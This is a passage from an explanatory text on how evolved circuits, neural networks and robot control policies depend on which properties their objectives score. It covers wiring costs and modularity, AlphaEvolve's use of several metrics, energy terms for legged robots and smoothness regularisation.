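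Other circuits depended on equipment that few people would think to vary in a test. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because it gave them a path to 0 volts. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Varying the conditions also doesn't help with a property that never affects performance in the tests. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system with one lens more than 20 metres thick. If the simulation treats glass as perfectly clear, changing the colour or angle of the light won't make thickness in itself a disadvantage. A more realistic simulation might penalise it. If the glass absorbed 0.2% of the light per centimetre, less than 2% would get through 20 metres, which would rule out the giant lens. But a lens half a metre thick would still pass about 90% of the light and might be just as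 useless in a camera. Optical tests don't measure whether a lens is too heavy, too expensive or too big for its housing, so the designer needs to limit thickness or add a term for it to the objective.

### Noise in simulation, and its price

Nick Jakobi, who worked on evolved robot controllers at Sussex in the 1990s, applied the same method inside simulations. A simulated robot differs from a real one in many small ways, and an evolved controller can come to depend on any of them, much as Thompson's circuit depended on its corner of the chip. Jakobi carefully modelled the features that the behaviour needed, such as the way a sensor's reading changes near a wall, and varied everything else at random from trial to trial. A controller that relied on one of the varied details did well in some trials and badly in others, which lowered its score.

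Jakobi and his colleagues Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot under different levels of simulated noise, then ran them on the real robot. Behaviour carried over very well when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise, and less well at other levels.

Random conditions also make the search slower, because a poor candidate can win by drawing easy trials. Suppose chance makes each candidate's results vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two candidates' true averages differ by 0.02. Each needs 50 independent trials before the standard deviation of the difference between their measured averages falls to 0.02, and even then the worse one comes out ahead about one time in six. Giving both candidates the same random conditions can reduce the number of trials needed, but one each will rarely be enough. Thompson could avoid a longer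 run by buying more chips, and someone using a simulation needs more computing time.

Requiring a circuit to work on every chip also limits what the search can find, because the circuit cannot use the peculiarities of a single chip, some of which are useful. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his first circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. One alternative is to keep the specialised circuits and evolve a new one whenever conditions change. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes hardware that could redesign itself in place on space missions, where temperatures may fall below −220 °C or exceed 470 °C. Thompson's circuit took about seven hours to adapt to a new region of its chip, which might be acceptable for a spacecraft but not for a factory that had to repeat the process for each of a million telephones.

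Simulation narrows the search further, because a candidate can use only the effects that someone has programmed. Bird and Layzell argue that this makes it practically impossible for a simulation to evolve a new kind of sensor. Random noise protects a controller against errors in the model, but it does not add effects the model omits. A simulation of Layzell's ten transistors would not have produced a radio unless he had thought to include the PCs.

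## Wiring cost in evolved neural networks

Adding a term for an omitted property often lowers the score on the original objective. Length penalties have ruined some runs of genetic programming, and the circuit that worked on four chips reacted more slowly than it needed to. But in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) added a penalty for wiring to a search for networks that recognise patterns, and the resulting networks recognised the patterns better. They were also more modular, although no term in the score rewarded modularity.

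### Measuring modularity

A neural network is modular if its nodes form clusters, with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters. Brains and networks of interacting genes are modular, and biologists disagree about why. A modular system is easier to rewire for a new purpose, but this benefits only later generations, so selection for it may be too weak to explain the modularity in nature. Neuroscientists since Santiago Ramón y Cajal have suggested that modules could instead be a by-product of selection for wiring that takes less material and energy to build, maintain and use. Clune and colleagues were the first to test this idea in an evolutionary experiment.

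They measured modularity with a standard quantity called Q:

Q = share of connections inside modules − share expected in a random network

Suppose a network has 20 connections and two modules, each with half of the connections' starting points and half of their end points. Random wiring would put about half of the connections inside modules. If 18 of the 20 are inside, Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If 14 are inside, Q is 0.2. A program looks for the division into modules that gives the highest Q, so even a randomly wired network usually gets a Q somewhat above zero.

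### An eight-pixel retina

Each network had eight inputs, one for each pixel of a small artificial retina. Certain patterns on the left four pixels counted as an object, and a slightly different set counted on the right four. In the main task, the network had to answer "true" only if there was an object on both sides. Its performance was the percentage of correct answers over all 256 possible patterns.

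This task divides naturally, since a network can check the left and right sides separately and then combine the results. But the score depended only on the final answer, so a network could also mix signals from both sides from the start.

In one condition, selection depended only on performance, and in the other it also depended on connection cost. Modularity itself did not affect selection in either condition. The connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of the connections, calculated after placing the internal nodes where they made the wiring as short as possible. Each condition had 50 runs, and each run evolved 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

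Networks evolved with the connection cost had a median modularity (Q) of 0.42, against 0.18 without it. The best division into two modules separated the left inputs from the right inputs in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The median network with the cost also answered all 256 patterns correctly, while the median network without it scored 0.98, or about five mistakes.

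The experimenters then took only networks that had perfected the first task and measured how quickly they adapted to a related one, in which an object on either side was enough. The median was 3 further generations with the wiring cost and 65 without it. In the opposite direction, from "either" to "both", the medians were 12 and 222.5.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the starting networks, because the cost remained in place after the switch and could have helped there too. The new task also used the same left and right sub-problems as the old one, which suits a network that already solves them separately. Perfect networks were, however, easier to obtain with the cost. On the "both" task, it took 110 runs to produce 50 of them with the cost (about 45% of runs) and 320 runs without it (about 16%).

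Performance and modularity also rose when the wiring cost counted connections instead of measuring their length, so the layout of the retina did not cause the increases. Adding a random number as a second score raised neither. On a task that required information from all eight pixels at once, the wiring cost still produced more modular networks, though less modular than on the retina task. Some of the increase in Q therefore comes from sparse wiring itself, whether or not the task has separate parts.

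### Selecting on two scores

Clune and colleagues used Pareto selection instead of subtracting the wiring cost from performance, which would have required choosing a weight for wiring relative to correct answers. In Pareto selection, one network dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front. Moving from one of them to another improves one score only by worsening the other.

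Here are four invented networks:

| Network | Correct answers | Wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 150 |
| B | 97% | 90 |
| C | 96% | 120 |
| D | 98% | 130 |

D dominates A because it performs equally well with less wiring. B dominates C because it is better on both scores. Neither B nor D dominates the other, so they form the Pareto front.

Treating the scores equally would protect B from D in every comparison. The experimenters wanted performance to matter more, so the program considers cost in only a random 25% of comparisons. In the other 75%, D beats B on performance alone. When neither network wins, the program picks the one whose combination of scores is less common in the population. If that choice is equally likely to go either way, D beats A 62.5% of the time, since it wins the quarter of comparisons that include cost and half of the rest. Including cost therefore favours the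 cheaper of two equally good networks, and occasionally lets a cheap network survive when it performs slightly worse.

Pareto selection can work even with a badly chosen setting. The results were similar when wiring cost counted in every comparison. A network with no connections would then be on the front, because no network has a lower wiring cost, but it could not displace the best performer, which is also on the front. With a weighted sum and too large a weight on wiring cost, the empty network would beat every other network, just as the walker that stands still wins when the energy penalty is too large. Pareto selection leaves the choice between the scores until the end of the run, when someone has to pick a network from the front. Clune and colleagues picked the best performer from each run.

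### How a burden can raise the score

A network's wiring cost does not contribute to its performance, and removing a connection can make its answers worse. Clune and colleagues tried to get sparse networks without a wiring cost by making mutations that remove connections ten times as likely as mutations that add them, but the networks kept just as many connections and did not become modular. In terms of the Price equation, the mutation bias lowered the number of connections, so selection must have raised it again. Networks that lost connections probably tended to give worse answers, so a search on performance alone selected against sparse wiring.

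Connections that help now can make later improvement harder. In a tangled network, a mutation that corrects an answer about the left side may spoil one about the right. Suppose one mutation in 20 improves answers about the left side, but four out of five of these do more harm on the right than good on the left. Then only one mutation in 100 is useful. If the two sides have separate wiring, nearly all the improvements on the left survive, and useful mutations are almost five times as common. A network with fewer connections also has fewer connection strengths to adjust.

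To see where good networks were, the experimenters ran a separate search for the best performer at each combination of wiring cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at many levels of both, including some with high cost and low modularity, which helps to explain why selecting for performance alone does not produce modules. But many of the runs that selected for performance alone had ended in regions where even this search found no perfect network. Adding wiring cost to the objective moved populations away from those regions, towards low-cost, modular networks. Among perfect networks below a certain cost, those with lower costs were more modular.

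The wiring cost therefore helps the search reach a good solution. The best possible non-modular network may still outperform the best modular one, and biologists generally expect it to. The retina task could not reveal such a loss because modular networks can get every answer right. On a task with no maximum score, the wiring cost might speed up early progress but limit later progress.

### Changing goals

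Another explanation for modularity doesn't require a wiring cost. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that networks became modular when the goal kept changing and each new goal combined the same sub-problems in a new way. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically and found that changing goals could also make evolution much faster than a constant goal.

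The retina task shows how this could work. If the goal alternates between recognising objects on both sides and recognising one on either side, a network with separate left and right modules only has to change how it combines their results, while a tangled network may have to change much more. The modular networks recover sooner after each switch and leave more offspring, so selection favours modularity over many generations even though the score doesn't measure it.

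Clune and colleagues compared the two explanations directly. With a fixed goal, the connection cost produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at the most favourable rate of change, and significantly more than they did when they changed too slowly. Using both together gave higher modularity than either alone.

The comparison shows that modularity can evolve without changing goals, but changing goals may still matter in nature. Clune and colleagues cite a study in which bacteria had more modular metabolic networks if their environments changed more often, as the rival account predicts. Good evidence that animal nervous systems have unusually short wiring supports the cost account. The cost is more speculative for gene networks, where a "connection" has no length. Deciding between the two accounts for a particular organism would require measuring how often its environment changes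 in the right way and the cost of each connection.

The kind of change matters as well as the rate. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that simulated hosts and parasites whose targets alternated showed no increase in modularity under any combination of parameters. Modules can also arise in a third way, through selection for new patterns of gene activity in particular body structures or conditions. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, found that gene networks became more modular after such selection. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that, in a similar model, sparse connections and random disturbances to the network's starting state each strengthened the modularity that this selection produced.

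A designer who wants modular networks will usually find it easier to penalize connections than to vary the goal. Counting connections takes one line of code, whereas varying the goal requires a family of tasks that share sub-problems and a suitable rate of switching between them.

### Hierarchy and forgetting

Many modular systems are also hierarchical, with small modules inside larger ones. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, tested whether a connection cost also produces hierarchy. Their main task had three levels of logic. A network could check whether both inputs in each pair were on, then whether exactly one of two neighbouring pairs passed, and then whether this was true of both halves of the input. Over 30 runs per condition, networks evolved with the cost were more hierarchical and more modular, and contained solutions to more of the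 sub-problems. Networks in both conditions eventually performed similarly, but those with the cost reached that level in fewer generations.

Hierarchy and modularity were closely correlated, so one might have been a by-product of the other. The experimenters therefore added a condition that kept the connection cost but also selected for low modularity. These networks were no more modular than those evolved for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical and adapted faster to a new problem. Mengistu and colleagues caution that sparse wiring could still explain some or all of the faster adaptation. In both conditions, the search also rewarded networks for behaving differently from the rest of the population, and without that reward neither condition reliably produced networks that worked.

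The other follow-up was about forgetting. A network that learns a new task often forgets an old one, because learning changes the connections that stored the old one. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, simulated animals that had to learn which foods were poisonous. Summer and winter had different foods, and each season returned three times in a lifetime. An animal that remembered the summer foods through the winter did not have to learn them again.

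Across 100 runs per condition, the median score was 0.94 with a connection cost and 0.78 without it. An animal that ate everything, or nothing, would score 0.5. To test whether memory explained the gap, the experimenters repeated the runs but erased what the animals had learned at the end of each season. Both conditions then scored 0.91. Erasing memory raised the score by 0.13 for networks without the cost and lowered it by 0.03 for networks with it, so most of the original gap came from old learning that interfered with new learning.

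Modularity may not fully explain the reduced forgetting. The wiring cost cut the median number of connections from 82 to 35.5, but raised the modularity score Q only from 0.20 to 0.25. Sparse wiring and modularity were both associated with better performance, and Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparseness itself might have reduced forgetting.

Mouret and Clune, who were on the original team, co-wrote both follow-ups, which extend the original work. Clune and colleagues also report an independent replication by a group that read an early version of their article and found that a connection cost made evolved computer-chip architectures modular. Results outside evolution are mixed. In 1992 Jacobs and Jordan found that favouring short connections made a learning network more modular, but Bullinaria (2001) did not get the same result with other learning algorithms. The review *Evolutionary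 robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* presents the retina experiment as a case study, which shows the experiment's influence but adds no new test.

### Several scores in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, shows its language models some of the programs it has already tested, with their scores, and then tests the new programs they write. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), who developed the system, make the broader claim in *AlphaEvolve* that even when only one metric is of interest, "optimizing for multiple metrics often improves results for the single target metric".

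They suggest that programs which do well on different metrics tend to have different structures. Showing a language model this wider range of good programs may lead it to more varied ideas, one of which may do well on the target metric. In the retina experiment, the second score worked differently, by moving the search towards networks that were easier to improve.

Novikov and colleagues introduce their explanation with "perhaps" and report no experiment testing it. They removed or replaced five other parts of the system, including the evolutionary process, the background information in the prompts and the larger language model. All five contributed to the results, but none of these tests compared one metric with several, so the claim is based on the developers' experience. A direct test would be to run the system on the target metric alone and again with extra metrics, using the same amount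 of computing. A third set of runs could use a random number as the extra metric, as Clune and colleagues did. If the random metric helped as much as the meaningful ones, variety alone would explain the benefit.

An extra metric can also restore a property that is hard to express as a formula. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program's simplicity, which a separate language model can grade. The system can then add the grade to the other scores or reject programs that don't meet a standard.

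Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, also recommends secondary metrics, without giving data. One of its examples is a program that plays matches. If the score counts only matches won, many programs tie, and the search cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Layzell rewarded output strength in his oscillator search for the same reason. The guide's solution is to add a smaller reward for points:

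score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible)

The fraction of points won cannot exceed 1, so if w is below 1, no number of points can outweigh an extra win. If w is 5, a program that wins two matches and 80% of the points scores 6, while one that wins three matches and 50% of the points scores 5.5. The guide warns that a badly weighted secondary metric can lead the search to improve that metric while doing worse on the real goal. It advises new users to consider starting with a single objective.

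## Energy use and smoothness in robot control

A simulated robot's score doesn't reflect wasted energy or jerky movement unless someone adds terms for them. On a real robot, they drain the battery, overheat the motors and wear out the joints. Engineers usually train a policy in simulation before copying it to the hardware, so leaving these terms out can damage the robot even if it caused no problems in simulation. Two papers, from 2020 and 2021, report training robots with and without terms for smoothness and energy, and later work has built on both papers.

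### Energy on a four-legged robot

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg, to move at a set speed. Engineers often programmed a gait such as a walk or a trot in advance. Fu and colleagues specified no gait and used a reward with three parts:

reward = forward term − 0.04 × power + survival bonus

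The forward term subtracts 20 points for every metre per second of difference between the robot's speed and its target, and penalises moving sideways and turning. Power is torque times joint velocity, added up over the robot's 12 motors. The robot receives a survival bonus of 20 times the target speed at every time step until it falls or the run ends.

A separate policy was trained for each of three target speeds. At 0.375 m/s the robot walked, putting down one foot at a time. At 0.9 m/s it trotted, with diagonally opposite feet landing together. At 1.5 m/s it bounced, spending about half of each cycle in the air. The policies produced the same gaits on the real robot without further training. Horses and sheep also change gait as they speed up, and biologists have attributed this to energy use, since each gait is energy-efficient only over a certain range of speeds.

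Without the energy term in the reward, every policy made the simulated robot tap its feet at high frequency. Fu and colleagues warn that such movements can burn out the motors and do not transfer to real hardware. The tapping may have helped the robot balance, in which case the search accepted higher energy use for a small gain. Training may also tend to produce fast movements, which would persist if the reward did not penalise them. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

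Engineers often add penalties by hand for high torque, abrupt changes in torque, slipping feet, fast joint movement and large actions. Fu and colleagues used none of these penalties, yet all five quantities fell during training. The drop alone is weak evidence that the energy term made the difference, because an untrained robot flails about and has room to improve on all five whatever the reward. The tapping in the runs without an energy term is better evidence.

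The energy savings varied with speed. Fu and colleagues compared their policies with a controller that follows a hand-coded gait and does not minimise the energy of the swinging legs. The learned walk used 65% less energy per metre than the hand-coded one, the learned trot 47% less, and the learned bounce 3% less.

### The price of a joule

The weights in this reward set the trade-off between speed and energy. A robot below its target speed gains 20 points for each extra metre per second and loses 0.04 points for each extra watt. Going faster therefore raises the reward as long as each extra metre takes less than 20 / 0.04 = 500 J.

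Walking earns more reward than standing still if it uses less than the same figure, 500 J per metre. A motionless robot loses 20 times the target speed in the forward term and gets that amount back as its survival bonus. Its joints do not move, so its power is zero and its total reward is zero. A robot that walks straight ahead at speed v, no faster than the target, and uses power P receives 20v − 0.04P, which is above zero when P/v, the energy used per metre, is below 500 J.

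The three learned gaits used about 31, 41 and 91 J per metre, all far below the limit (if the published figures, which have no unit, are in joules). An energy weight ten times as large would lower the limit to 50 J per metre. The walk and the trot would still score better than standing still, but the bounce would score worse.

A large weight on energy use does the most harm early in training. Fu and colleagues observed that the robot first learned to stand still, around epoch 500 of 15,000, and only later began to move. The robot's early steps may well use more than 500 J per metre, and they risk a fall, which ends the survival bonus. Training can refine a clumsy walk only if that walk already earns more reward than standing still, so a weight that suits the finished gait can be too large early on.

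Without the survival bonus, the robot would lose points at almost every step, so it could lose fewer points by falling over immediately.

The energy term also underestimates the energy a robot uses to stand still. It multiplies torque by joint velocity, so it is zero whenever a joint isn't moving, but a real motor draws current to hold up a leg. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they could only estimate the energy the hardware would use.

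### Rough ground in place of a term

The energy term was not enough to produce good gaits. When Fu and colleagues trained with it on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. The successful runs used uneven simulated ground, even for gaits that the robot later performed on a level floor.

On a flat floor, the step that uses the least energy barely lifts the foot. On uneven ground, a low foot catches on bumps and the robot slows down or falls, which reduces the forward term or the survival bonus. The reward therefore favours lifting the feet, even though it has no term for doing so. Earlier projects had added a reward for foot clearance and pushed the simulated robot during training to make it stable. Training on uneven ground replaced both, much as testing on four chips replaced a term for portability in Thompson and Layzell's circuit.

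Terrain did not replace every term. For very rough ground, Fu and colleagues suggest adding penalties for hard impacts to protect the hardware.

Training on flat ground can also work if the designer adds more terms to the reward. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, trained another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, on a flat floor. They combined an energy term with penalties for collisions, abrupt actions and a tilted body, and got stable gaits that transferred to the real robot. The two papers used different robots and different forms of reward, so comparing them does not show which of the added penalties made flat ground usable.

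High steps use more energy, and a robot on rough terrain needs them only in some places. If it can't see a step coming, it has to lift its feet high everywhere or find the step by touch. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) gave a Unitree Go2 a map of the ground around it, and the robot lifted its feet 2.28 cm on flat ground and 5.72 cm on uneven ground. A robot trained with the same energy term but no map kept one leg far out in front to feel for obstacles, and it managed only much easier terrain.

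### One weight for every speed

Fu and colleagues also tried to train one policy for all speeds. It learned only to walk and trot, and trotted at high speeds where bouncing would have used less energy. They avoided this by first training a policy for each of the three speeds and then using those as teachers for the combined one.

Liang and colleagues blame the fixed energy weight for part of the difficulty. Power rises with speed, so the same weight can be too light for a slow walk and too heavy for a run. They divided power by speed and put the result into an exponential. For a robot moving in a straight line, this gives

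energy reward = exp(−energy per metre / 1,000)

with energy per metre in joules. A robot that uses 50 W at 0.5 m/s and one that uses 200 W at 2 m/s both spend 100 J per metre, and both receive about 0.90. In Fu and colleagues' reward, the first would lose 2 points and the second 8. Liang and colleagues also changed how they count power. They added up absolute values, because a motor does not recharge the battery when it brakes. If one joint pushes with 10 W while another brakes with 10 W, this method counts 20 W, whereas the earlier formula counts zero.

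Their reward for following the commanded speed also lies between 0 and 1, so an energy weight of 1 puts the two on a similar scale. With this weight, a single policy walked at low speeds, trotted from about 1.1 m/s and added airborne phases from about 1.7 m/s. With a weight of zero, the robot bounced at every speed, and a weight of 0.5 saved little energy. With a weight of 1.5, it stopped moving whenever the command exceeded 1.9 m/s. The usable weights at high speeds therefore lay within a factor of three, a much narrower range than in the invented example of walkers A and B.

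Researchers usually compare such results by cost of transport:

cost of transport = power / (weight × speed)

Weight here is the robot's mass times gravitational acceleration, so the result has no unit and can be used to compare robots of different sizes. The result also equals the energy used per metre divided by the weight. A value of 0.26, roughly that of Fu and colleagues' walk, means the robot uses as much energy to move one metre forward as it would take to lift it 26 cm.

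The most energy-efficient gait depends on speed. In *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trotting at 0.5 m/s had a cost of transport (a measure of the energy used to travel a given distance) of 1.09, against 1.49 for pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together. At 2 m/s, pronking was more efficient, at 1.08 against 1.16. A controller that adapted its gait had a cost of transport 15% to 21% lower than the most efficient fixed gait at each of the four speeds tested.

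### Energy terms in 2025 and 2026

Kordos and colleagues reward the robot for following the commanded velocity, subtract a penalty for power, and do not specify a gait. They raise the penalty's weight gradually, from zero to its final value over 12,000 training iterations, so that the robot can learn to move while the penalty is small instead of learning early on to stand still.

Kordos and colleagues also set limits on torque, joint velocity, joint acceleration, changes in action and body tilt. The usual method is to subtract a penalty for each violation, but they treat a violation as a chance, up to 25% per step, that the run ends there, which reduces the value of all later rewards. A robot that earns one point per step, with later points discounted by 1% per step, has an expected total of 100. If it breaks a limit at every step and faces the full 25% risk, its total drops to about 3, a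 loss that no moderate gain in speed can make up for.

Twelve runs of most versions, and three of the version with penalties, gave these averages in simulation:

| Version | Cost of transport | Limit violations | Terrain level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.28 | 0.5% | 3.11 |
| No energy term | 1.18 | 0.86% | 3.72 |
| No limits | 1.53 | 53.4% | 2.5 |
| Limits as penalties | 0.34 | 1.9% | 3.01 |
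| Conventional reward with many terms | 0.64 | 13.3% | 3.0 |

Adding the energy term cut the cost of transport by 76% and changed the gait from bounding to trotting. It also made the robot somewhat worse at crossing rough terrain. From the simulation alone, one could reasonably conclude that the designer had to choose between energy efficiency and ability on rough terrain.

The physical robot gave a different result. On flat ground, both versions succeeded in all five trials, with a cost of transport of 1.49 without the energy term and 0.73 with it. On a course with two platforms and a downward ramp, the version with the energy term, which trotted, succeeded in four of five trials, while the version without it, which bounded, succeeded in none. The bounding robot had no foot on the ground about a quarter of the time, so small timing errors mattered more. When Kordos and colleagues added a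 20-millisecond delay to the simulation, the bounding robot's speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, while the trotting robot's rose only from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s. The original simulation had no such delay, so its results overstated how well the bounding gait would work.

Without limits, the energy term did not even save energy. The policy exploited inaccuracies in the simulator, exceeded a limit more than half the time and had the highest cost of transport in the table. Its movements would not have worked on a real robot. Fu and colleagues got usable gaits without explicit limits of this kind, so the result may depend on the robot and the simulator.

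Other recent methods change where the energy term acts. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), Issa, Singh and colleagues found that a single policy for gait, movement and energy is highly sensitive to reward design. They train a fast policy to move the joints and a slower one to adapt the gait, and only the slower one minimises cost of transport. *ECO* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, makes energy a constraint. Its review of earlier work finds that controllers which consider energy only indirectly, for example by limiting torque, often sacrifice energy efficiency for stability. In *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025), a term for softening impacts cut the cost of transport by 18.4% at 1 m/s and 2.8% at 2 m/s, even in a robot already rewarded for its style of movement.

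### Smoothness in one dimension

A jerky policy changes its commands sharply from one moment to the next. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues showed in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that such policies can arise even in a trivial task, where an agent has to follow a goal along a line. At each step the agent observes its distance from the goal and chooses how far to move. There is no noise, momentum or delay, so the best action is to move by the observed distance.

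The trained agents behaved more like a switch, moving hard in one direction or the other. Suppose the goal is 0.3 to the right and the largest possible move is 1. The ideal agent moves 0.3 and stops. A switching agent moves 1 to the right and overshoots by 0.7, then moves 1 back to the left and is 0.3 short again. It repeats this forever, with an average error of 0.5.

The ideal agent is both smoother and more accurate, so the reward did not cause the oscillation. Mysore and colleagues suspect that agents learn to oscillate early in training and cannot escape this pattern through small improvements. If so, a smoothness term helps the search in the same way the wiring cost did in the retina task.

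The smoothness term can also be weighted too heavily. An agent that covers half the remaining distance at each step has errors of 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 and so on, which add up to 0.6. The ideal agent moves once and stops, so its errors add up to 0.3. But the slower agent's moves shrink gradually, and the changes between them add up to only 0.15, against 0.3 for the ideal agent. If the score subtracts the total error and a weight times the total change, the slower agent scores higher than the ideal agent once the weight exceeds 2. Below 2, the ideal agent scores higher than both of the others, even at a weight of zero. The smoothness term is therefore unnecessary for ranking the three agents correctly, though it made a large difference to what training found.

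### Two smoothness terms

Mysore and colleagues named their method CAPS, short for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness. It subtracts two terms from the quantity that training maximises:

objective = expected reward − λ₁ × temporal change − λ₂ × spatial change

Temporal change is the distance between the actions the policy chooses in two consecutive states. Spatial change is the distance between its actions in the current state and in a slightly altered copy of that state, made by adding random noise. The temporal term discourages sudden changes in action, and the spatial term discourages overreaction to small sensor errors. For example, if a policy multiplies a sensor reading by 50, an error of 0.01 in the reading shifts its command by 0.5.

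These terms leave the reward function unchanged. In many algorithms the reward affects the policy only through a second network that estimates future reward, and those estimates can be inaccurate. A computer can calculate smoothness directly from the policy's outputs, so Mysore and colleagues saw no need to rely on the estimates for it. The designer still has to choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

To measure the result, they split each control signal into its frequencies and averaged the strength of each frequency multiplied by the frequency itself. A high value means strong, rapid oscillation. They tested four common algorithms on four simulated tasks, with 11 trained agents for each combination. The results for TD3, one of the algorithms, were:

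| Task | Reward without terms | Reward with terms | Roughness without terms (× 1,000) | Roughness with terms (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −152.7 | −172.8 | 43.9 | 5.9 |
| Lunar lander | 271.1 | 270.3 | 37.9 | 16.7 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −6.52 | −6.34 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 3,088 | 3,872 | 9.1 | 7.9 |

On the pendulum task, reward fell because a smoother policy takes longer to swing the pendulum upright. On the lander task, roughness fell by more than half with almost no loss of reward. The smoothness terms reduced roughness in all 16 combinations of algorithm and task, while average reward fell in nine and rose in seven. Average reward rose for all four algorithms on the Ant task, but those gains are uncertain because agents trained in the same way varied widely.

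The choice of algorithm also affected smoothness. On the pendulum, SAC and PPO had a roughness of about 9 without any smoothness term, while TD3 and DDPG had more than 40, although all four were trained on the same reward function. This is an example of search bias. SAC and PPO learn policies that choose actions partly at random, which Mysore and colleagues suggest helps them explore more widely. Smoother policies did not always perform well. PPO scored −669 on the pendulum, far below the others, and on the Ant task the smoothest algorithm without the smoothness terms was DDPG, which had by far the lowest reward.

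### A drone that used less current

Mysore and colleagues then tested their terms on a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The policy had to make the drone turn at the rates a pilot commanded. They compared the policy with an older learned controller, Neuroflight, and with a conventional PID controller, which computes its commands from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

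| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees per second) | Current in flight (A) | Roughness in simulation (× 1,000) | Roughness in flight (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| Both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

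With both terms, current fell by 79%, from Neuroflight's 22.87 A to 4.86 A. Tracking error rose by the same percentage, from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for real flight. The PID controller had lower current and lower error than Neuroflight. The smoothed policy is preferable to PID only if saving about 3 A is worth an extra 4 degrees per second of error.

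Neuroflight's designers had already used elaborate rewards to make it smooth in simulation, but the smoothness did not carry over to the hardware. The motors could overheat, and only a handful of the trained controllers were fit to fly. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the controllers overfit the complicated rewards and the simulated physics. The experiment therefore compares two ways of training for smoothness, so the drop in current does not measure the effect of adding a smoothness term to an objective that had none.

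The new policies were also less smooth on hardware than in simulation. With the temporal term alone, roughness was 0.056 in simulation and 1.10 in flight, about 20 times as high. With the spatial term added, it was about eight times as high in flight as in simulation. A simulation without realistic sensor noise shows little of this problem, because a policy that overreacts to errors looks smooth as long as there are no errors.

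Smoothness terms could not make up for physics missing from the simulator. Policies trained only on tracking error and smoothness used little motor power, which worked in simulation. The real drone needed a steady thrust of about 30% to counter gravity, so Mysore and colleagues had to restore a reward for minimum thrust.

Smoothing a jerky policy's commands with a filter after training tends to make the policy overcorrect, because the filter delays or alters the commands and the system no longer responds as it did in training. When Mysore and colleagues tried this on the one-dimensional task, some filters caused slight overshoot, and one led to a complete loss of control.

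### Why energy and smoothness improve together

Rapid reversals take energy, so an objective that rewards either low energy use or smooth movement can improve the other even if it omits it. Fu and colleagues included energy use in their objective and also got gentler movements. Mysore and colleagues' drone used less current when the objective rewarded smoothness.

If a joint swings a leg back and forth through a fixed angle, doubling the frequency doubles the leg's speed. It also quadruples the torque needed to turn the leg around, since the motor must reverse twice the speed in half the time. Power is torque times speed, so it rises eightfold. An energy term therefore penalises high-frequency tapping heavily, and a smoothness term that halves the frequency of an unnecessary movement can save most of its energy.

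*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) reports the same connection on a real robot, whose policy became smooth and energy-efficient after training with a smoothness term. Liang and colleagues found that their energy term also improved accuracy. Their simulated robot followed a semicircle more closely with the term because it made fewer movements unrelated to the task.

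However, a designer who cares about both energy use and smoothness cannot count on getting one by scoring the other. In the experiments by Kordos and colleagues, the robot without an energy term almost always kept its joint acceleration and changes in action within the limits, but its bounding gait used four times as much energy as the trot. The robot with an energy term but no limits violated them more than half the time.

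### Smoothness terms in 2025 and 2026

*ZAPS-DA* (2026) calls CAPS "the canonical approach" to smooth actions. Most later methods extend its temporal and spatial terms, according to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026). The main complaint is that these terms can smooth actions too much. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) tested light and heavy weights for the terms on a manipulation task with 150 starting layouts. The robot succeeded 96.0% of the time with the light weights and 73.3% with the heavy ones.

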